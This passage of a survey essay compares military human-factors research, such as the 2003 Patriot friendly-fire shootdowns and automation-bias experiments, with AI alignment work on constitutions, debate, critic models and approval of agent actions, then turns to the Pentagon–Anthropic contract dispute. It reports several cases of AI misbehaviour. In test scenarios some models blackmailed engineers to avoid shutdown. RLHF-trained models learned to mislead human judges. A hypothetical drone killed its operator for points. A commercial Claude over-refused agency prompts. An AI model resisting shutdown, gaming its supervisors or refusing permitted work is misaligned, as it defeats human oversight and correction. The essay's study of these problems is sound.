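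Those two papers would have been relevant, because anyone who builds a robot that can refuse orders has to decide whether it may refuse to stop. Arkin's governor avoids the problem because it can refuse only attacks. Briggs and Scheutz's robot checks orders in general against its five conditions, and they describe no exception for an order to stop.

### Written principles for language models

AI companies now write down how their language models should behave. Anthropic's "constitution" explains how its Claude models should act and why. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions partly by who gave them, much as Briggs and Scheutz's fourth condition does.

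Constitutions do a similar job to the rules in Arkin's governor but work differently. Each of Arkin's rules has an English description for the operator and a logical formula for the software, and only the formula affects whether the robot fires. A constitution has only the English text, which affects the model through training. The trained model can refuse a request without looking up a rule, so it may handle a case that nobody foresaw, but nobody can work out from the text exactly what it will refuse. Because the mechanisms are so different, a constitution is not a rediscovery of the governor. Constitutions, like Pentagon directives, are also a poor place to look for citations.

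Briggs and colleagues object to systems that learn how to act from human behavior or preferences without explicit principles, because such systems can't justify a decision by citing a principle. They also warn against relying only on language models such as GPT-3 to generate robots' speech. A constitution addresses part of the first objection by making the principles explicit. A model can cite them when it refuses, although the reason it gives may not be what caused the refusal.

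In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to train a model so that good behavior carries over to new situations. They started from an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas. Some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4, an older model, did so up to 96% of the time. The incentive that Soares and colleagues had derived on paper thus had an experimental counterpart, though only in invented scenarios.

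The simplest remedy was to train the models on similar dilemmas. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this improved their scores on the test but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. The training also made the test less useful as a warning.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training cases in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. In experiments on older Claude models, this reduced the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the training cases were quite different from it. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail on the test.

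Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments with the *Alignment Pretraining* team's documents about misbehaving AI. Training on these documents made a model behave worse in situations similar to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, documents about well-behaved AI and documents about misbehaving AI led to about the same scores.

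These findings support the main objection to relying on a constitution, that good behavior in the situations developers have tested may not carry over to others. If a model never blackmails anyone in a fictional office, a military tester still has little evidence of how it would behave while planning an air strike. The findings do not contradict Kutasov and colleagues' results, because the two companies used different models and training documents.

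## How well people supervise automated systems

When tests cannot establish how a system will behave, militaries and AI companies both rely on a person to watch it and step in if needed. In the off-switch game, the value of this supervision depends on how often the supervisor makes mistakes. Human-factors researchers have measured such mistakes since at least 1950.

### Why rare failures make poor monitors

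The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often think the operator is unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks that designers can't automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

People are bad at watching for faults. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. If a plant fails once a year, its operator will probably not be paying close attention when it does. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often would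 keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting it.

Taking over is hard too, because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator corrects a process with a few well-timed adjustments, but one who has only been watching tends to overshoot and then can't easily tell whether the fault or the correction is making the process unstable. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, even though an emergency demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

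Bainbridge also described a problem that alignment researchers now treat as part of their own field. A company installs a computer to make decisions better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check them. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment had been good enough for that, the company might not have needed the computer. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge wrote, 33 years before Amodei and colleagues listed scalable oversight as a research problem.

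One of Bainbridge's remedies was to have the computer make decisions using methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Another was to make automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Her paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The problems she listed lasted, and three decades later Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to them in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* to see how well engineers had dealt with them.

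### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot, on and off, since the late 1970s. The system can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it.

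The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A Patriot console displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them rather than an ambiguous radar return that they might have puzzled over. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply.

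The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal reports that the crew were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

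*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points but listed eight contributing factors. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

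A person decided to fire at the Tornado, but nearly everything that person knew came from the computer that had made the mistake. The crew had little time and little awareness of the context, and van Diggelen and colleagues argue that human control is meaningful only when people have enough of both.

Commanders responded by adding a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone had to take a second look before anything could fire. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, which meant that readying the launchers would let them fire without a further order. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor reached the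 place where the missile should have been, found the F-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this pattern a "moral crumple zone", in which a person who never had real control takes the blame for a badly designed system.

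The operators' trust was easy to understand. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war, so Patriot units shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But there were only nine enemy missiles to engage, so two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know this percentage, which can be high even when a system shoots down very few friendly aircraft per flight.

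After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and had not returned it when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications and added cases like those of 2003 to their training. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. According to Hawley, similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

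Other accounts emphasize different causes. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing acknowledged that officers had become worse at keeping track of aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootings further back, to how the military buys and develops software. Both explanations are compatible with Hawley's, because the software and the training together determined what the crew could do in the minute they had.

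In 1992, Hawley summarized the research on people and automation in an unpublished paper for the air defense community. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. After the shootings, an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army had ignored human-factors research by its own psychologist, on its own weapon, for 11 years, so sharing an employer evidently does not ensure that people use each other's work.

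### Experiments on automation bias

An accident shows that people can trust a machine too much, but not how often they do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly hidden picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was correct.

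The people who knew least about AI changed their answers after advice from an AI about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

However, some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can hardly do a task have good reason to take advice, so the curve is better evidence of how willing people are to rely on AI than of whether they rely on it too much.

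Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring the error itself. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

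Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for the Pentagon, which relies on operators knowing what a system can do. But the experiment can't show that military training made the difference, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets were also volunteers taking a survey, with a tiny amount of course credit at stake.

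People also make the opposite error and reject good advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In their own experiment, they report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those when the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

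Kahn and colleagues also quote a 2016 review that supports Bainbridge's main point. The review found that people make significantly more errors of this kind when an aid is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

None of these participants was operating a weapon. *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison, 2025) screened 642 publications for research on what influences operators' decisions to use such weapons in the field. None directly examined how operators make those decisions, and most were about governance, design or development. The policy debate relies heavily on operators' judgment, which researchers have barely studied.

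### Supervising a system that knows more

Alignment researchers began with the task Bainbridge called impossible, and have tried to use other AI systems to help people do the checking.

One method is debate between two models, with a person as the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), tested this with people as the debaters. The debaters could read a long story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

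The Patriot crew were like the judge who hears from only one expert. If a second program had argued that the track might be an aircraft with a broken transponder, descending toward an airbase, the crew would have had a reason to wait. But reading a debate takes time, and they had only a minute. The debate experiments also used questions with known answers that a quotation could often settle, but no quotation can prove that a battle plan will work.

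A second method is to train a model to criticize another model's work. OpenAI researchers did this for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic found more of the deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with the critic made fewer of these false reports than it did alone. This is a better result for human supervisors than most, since they improved the critic's output by filtering it. However, supervisors could trust the critic too much, just as they could the model it checks.

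Training a model on its supervisors' approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge the correctness of answers that a model produced before and after this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

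Although nobody had asked for deceptive answers, the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and wrote programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try but failed on other inputs. The same thing had happened earlier in the 2017 experiment on human feedback, where a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object. The time limit probably made people easier to mislead, but supervisors at work are often in a hurry too.

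### Approving what AI agents do

Coding agents have made this kind of supervision routine. An agent can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and by default it may ask permission first. In a 2026 engineering post on its coding tool, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The company described the result as approval fatigue and introduced an automated check to make some of the decisions for them.

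A high approval rate does not by itself show that supervisors are careless. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect supervisor would approve 98% of them. Someone who rejected 7% of requests at random would have a lower approval rate but catch only about 7% of the harmful ones. To find out how well people supervise agents, researchers would also need to know how many of the approved actions were harmful.

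Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, tracked how people's habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, much as the Army did when it switched Patriot to automatic. This may be sensible, because a person who steps in when something looks wrong can do more good than one who approves every action. But it depends on people noticing problems, and Bainbridge thought they could not sustain the attention this requires.

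The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, written by a software practitioner, applies Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation" to office workers who monitor AI agents. It is an opinion piece with no measurements.

### A supervisor's arithmetic

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. Its supervisor catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 3% of the right ones. The supervisor stops 12 errors and lets 8 through, but also overrides about 29 correct recommendations, so most of the supervisor's interventions are mistakes.

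This supervisor blocks 29 correct actions to stop 12 errors, so it is worth having only if an error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as blocking a correct action. It is well worth having for a coding agent, where a blocked action might waste a minute and an error might delete a database. The answer is much less clear for a Patriot crew, because blocking a correct action might let a missile hit a barracks.

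| Case | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct actions blocked | How much worse an error must be for supervision to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, 60% caught | 12 | 8 | 29 | 2.5 times |
| 2 errors, 60% caught | 1.2 | 0.8 | 30 | 25 times |
| 2 errors, 30% caught | 0.6 | 1.4 | 30 | 50 times |
| 20 errors, 36% caught | 7.2 | 12.8 | 29 | 4 times |

In the second row, engineers have made the system ten times more accurate. The supervisor is as good as before but now blocks 25 correct actions for every error stopped. In the third row, the supervisor has also become less attentive because errors are so rare, which is the problem Bainbridge described, but only 1.4 errors get through, compared with eight in the first row. Improving a system can therefore still make it safer overall when the supervisor gets worse, provided the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones.

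The last row shows the problem that concerns alignment researchers. The system makes as many errors as in the first row, but training on approval has made them more convincing. If the share of errors that the supervisor accepts rises by 24 percentage points, as it did on the reading questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment, nearly 13 errors get through. A manager who tracked only the supervisor's objections would see fewer of them and might conclude that the system had improved.

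### Where the parallel holds

Researchers in both fields have found that a supervisor can appear to be in control while approving bad decisions. In both, the supervisor has little time, sees few errors and depends on the supervised system for information. This parallel is more likely to be an independent rediscovery than the ones about stopping or refusing, because the findings are about human behavior, which has changed little in the past four decades.

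The reference lists provide some support for that description. Horowitz and Kahn cite 66 works, including Hawley's report and the British summary of the Tornado inquiry, but none on scalable oversight. The closest is a survey of American attitudes to AI by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The alignment papers on corrigibility and the off-switch game cite no human-factors research. But Horowitz and Kahn do not cite Bainbridge either, so the lack of a citation to her is only weak evidence that a paper comes from a separate community.

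Some alignment researchers saw that they needed help. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as a safety method, and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that only experiments with people can show how well they judge AI, and that machine-learning researchers were poorly prepared to run such experiments.

The parallel is weaker when the system is more capable than its supervisor. Hawley wants operators to train on hard cases that teach them when to doubt the computer. This works for Patriot because instructors can find out afterward whether a track was a missile or a Tornado. If nobody can tell whether an AI system's plan is sound, instructors have no correct answers to train operators with. Also, nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, whereas engineers wrote the rules for the computers Bainbridge discussed and could check them at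 leisure, even if the operator could not do so in real time.

The two fields also differ in where errors come from. The Patriot computer misidentified the Tornado because its criteria were too broad. Those criteria stayed the same however crews responded, so crews could in principle learn which tracks to doubt. By contrast, when developers train a model on its supervisors' approval, the errors that supervisors catch become rarer and the ones they miss remain. Teaching supervisors to spot a particular trick may help only until the next round of training.

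## Military use of frontier AI models since 2023

If researchers in the two fields ignore each other's work because they work in separate institutions, they should have started reading it once militaries adopted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In 2023, a story about a hypothetical drone had already raised concerns common to both fields.

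### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a simulated test. Robinson and Bridgewater reported his account in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In it, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites. The operator would sometimes refuse, Hamilton said, "but it got its points by killing that threat" (quoted in DroneXL, 2023), so the drone attacked the operator. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

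Hamilton soon withdrew the claim. In the society's correction, which The War Zone printed, he admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. But he stood by the reasoning, saying "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible.

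Suppose, hypothetically, that the drone gets 10 points per site and finds ten sites, and the operator vetoes three. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator earns 100 if nobody is left to object. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that to 50, so the drone goes back to obeying until it finds that destroying the tower carries no penalty and still earns 100. Soares and colleagues had analyzed this shutdown problem eight years earlier, and they distrusted penalties for the same reason.

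The drone story has a flaw that a military engineer would probably notice first. If the drone needs a "go" before it fires, it can't get permission or earn points after killing the operator or cutting the link. The scenario works only if the drone may fire when it receives no answer, which would put the operator on the loop (able to veto a strike) rather than in it (required to approve one). The Pentagon wrote the rule on lost links that it dropped in 2023 for roughly this case. A drone might still find a reason to forge the "go" or mislead the person giving it, but that is a different scenario and requires a much more capable machine.

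Hamilton used the story of an AI drone killing its operator to argue for ethics. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as saying that nobody can discuss AI and autonomy without discussing ethics. To an alignment researcher, the story was a textbook example of a badly chosen reward. It can illustrate both points even if the test never happened, but it isn't evidence for either. Alignment writers had long repeated a military story that may also be apocryphal, about the Army's tank-spotting network. Each field has therefore told a cautionary tale about the other's subject without being able to point to an experiment.

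### How the laboratories came to work for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's major contracts with frontier AI companies came in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic got its contract. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through the company's partners. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google also had a $200 million contract, at first for unclassified systems, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

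Claude Gov came with fewer safeguards than the public version. The public model had software that could detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

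An early problem arose in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Government lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly, although nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

### The break with Anthropic

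In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

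Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

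Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

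Although Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, he based his case mostly on reliability rather than alignment. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. In an earlier email, he had explained the proposed limits by the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", terms a military tester could also have used.

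He based his argument about surveillance on civil liberties. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for everyone at once. A promise to obey the law doesn't protect people from this if the law permits it.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main limit is a Pentagon directive, which the department can change by itself. "Lawful use" therefore restricts weapons a good deal less than it seems to.

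The Pentagon's public argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" so that a company could not jeopardize critical operations. The denial about weapons is odd because the department has had a procedure for approving them since 2012, so perhaps Parnell meant weapons run by Claude.

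The worry about operations was more serious. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Anthropic later said that its two limits covered broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making". A commander could still reasonably dislike a contract that required a call to the supplier for an urgent exception.

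The two sides weren't quite using the same definition either. Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons" take people "out of the loop entirely", while the directive's category also includes weapons that an operator supervises. Using Claude in a supervised weapon might have been acceptable under Amodei's wording, though perhaps not under a contract that simply said "lethal autonomous warfare".

Hardly anyone in the dispute asked who would answer for a wrongful killing, which is usually the first question philosophers of armed robots ask. By Sparrow's reasoning, a public warning like Amodei's passes the risk to the military, but Amodei did not treat the warning as enough. He said Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk", so he evidently thought a supplier remains responsible even after a customer accepts the danger.

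### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes," with qualifications. A clause added on March 2 prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data.

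Google's later agreement for classified work allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. Tom's Hardware reports that it also requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | What the company can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the Pentagon rejected these terms) | No lethal autonomous warfare | Rely on the contract. It cannot see or stop what the model does once deployed. |
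| OpenAI | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or policy requires human control | Run the model in the cloud with its own safety software, which it can update, and end the contract after a violation |
| Google | The model "should not be used for" them without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Very little. It has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. |

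OpenAI's limit is weaker than its red line because it applies only where some rule requires human control. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is not such a rule, so the limit never applies. OpenAI relies more on supplying the model only through the cloud, since it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That reasoning is persuasive for a drone that has to work through jamming, but less so for a weapon with a good data link, which could in principle receive its targets from a server.

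In a new step, OpenAI's contract cites Directive 3000.09 by number and date and repeats its requirement for verification, validation and testing in realistic conditions. A leading AI laboratory has therefore made a defense autonomy document part of its own safeguards. OpenAI also says that the contract fixes the policies as they stood at signing, which could matter now that the Pentagon has orders to review the directive.

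OpenAI also promises "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." Their role is to help the government and improve the systems over time. A person in the loop normally approves actions, but nothing in the published terms gives these researchers that power. Google's phrase also mixes the Pentagon's word, "appropriate," with the campaigners' word, "control."

More than 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse classified work altogether. They warned in a letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" unless Google refused. The same was true for Anthropic, even with its stricter contract. After an internal ethics review, Google did leave a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

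On May 1 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All are for "lawful operational use". The department did not publish the contracts. In July Warren asked for their full text. She also asked how the department decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate" and how it checks AI-generated targeting information.

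### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. It has won one case and lost the other.

In the Northern District of California, Anthropic challenged the designation under a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27 the court ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The evidence against the Pentagon included its continued negotiations with Anthropic in March and the government's later talks with the company about using a newer model, Mythos.

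The Washington case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition. On September 25 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform national security functions. The law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive subversion and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

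The designation under the 2018 law therefore stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

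Alignment ideas appear throughout these cases, but seldom for their usual purpose. The California order explains that Anthropic uses "alignment" techniques to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably, and that language models can diverge from their trainers' goals. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

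Alignment researchers regularly raise such concerns about models, but they usually worry about what a model might do against its developer's wishes, whereas the Pentagon was worried about the developer. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a deployed Claude model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it, and the California court found no explanation in the record for why those tests would miss a hidden bias. An alignment researcher could have offered the usual explanation, that a capable model may behave differently when it is being tested. But that would apply to every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box system.

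The appeals court had a better answer. It reasoned that the military will want newer models, since it cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", and that each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape what Claude will do. This is true, but it seems to apply to OpenAI too, which can update its safety software while the military is using the model.

The outside briefs in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War show that the two communities had partly come together. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a separate one, also supporting Anthropic, a day later.

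### Research that crosses the line

Research papers are a fairer test of scholarly citation than court papers and contracts. Browne and Bailey, who made alignment a test of military readiness, cite both literatures in their 20 references. On the defense side, they cite Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, and Directive 3000.09, and on the alignment side, a 2023 survey of the field by Jiaming Ji and colleagues and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

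Browne and Bailey draw less on alignment research than they appear to. They cite the survey to define alignment, and *Concrete Problems* for the claim that current advances make alignment increasingly feasible to test, although that paper is a 2016 list of unsolved problems. They want every system to have a "kill switch" but cite nothing on corrigibility. They also cite a 2017 version of the directive, which the Pentagon had replaced two years before they wrote. Van Diggelen and colleagues' alignment references were just as marginal to their argument.

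DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work that is closer in substance to alignment research. Its In the Moment program, which began in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as whom to treat first when casualties outnumber medics. Researchers describe how a trusted person weighs such choices, build an algorithm to decide in the same way, and score how well the two match. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) tried this with 62 triage scenarios, using prompts to steer several open models toward each of six attributes of a decision-maker, such as fairness.

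"Alignment" here means resemblance to a particular person. That makes it measurable, which alignment in the usual sense often is not. However, an algorithm that matches a medic perfectly will also copy the medic's mistakes. It may also match the medic's decisions for different reasons, and so diverge in a new, sixty-third scenario.

A second DARPA program, ASIMOV, is developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Browne and Bailey would need something like these benchmarks to apply their alignment criterion, since they don't specify how much alignment is enough.

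Research on simulated crises has brought the two fields closest together. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, had language models run eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested tended to escalate. The AI safety researcher Max Lamparth and the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider worked on that paper and then on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which, unlike most such studies, compared the models with human experts. It put 214 national security experts, in teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and the wording of the instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made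 no significant difference.

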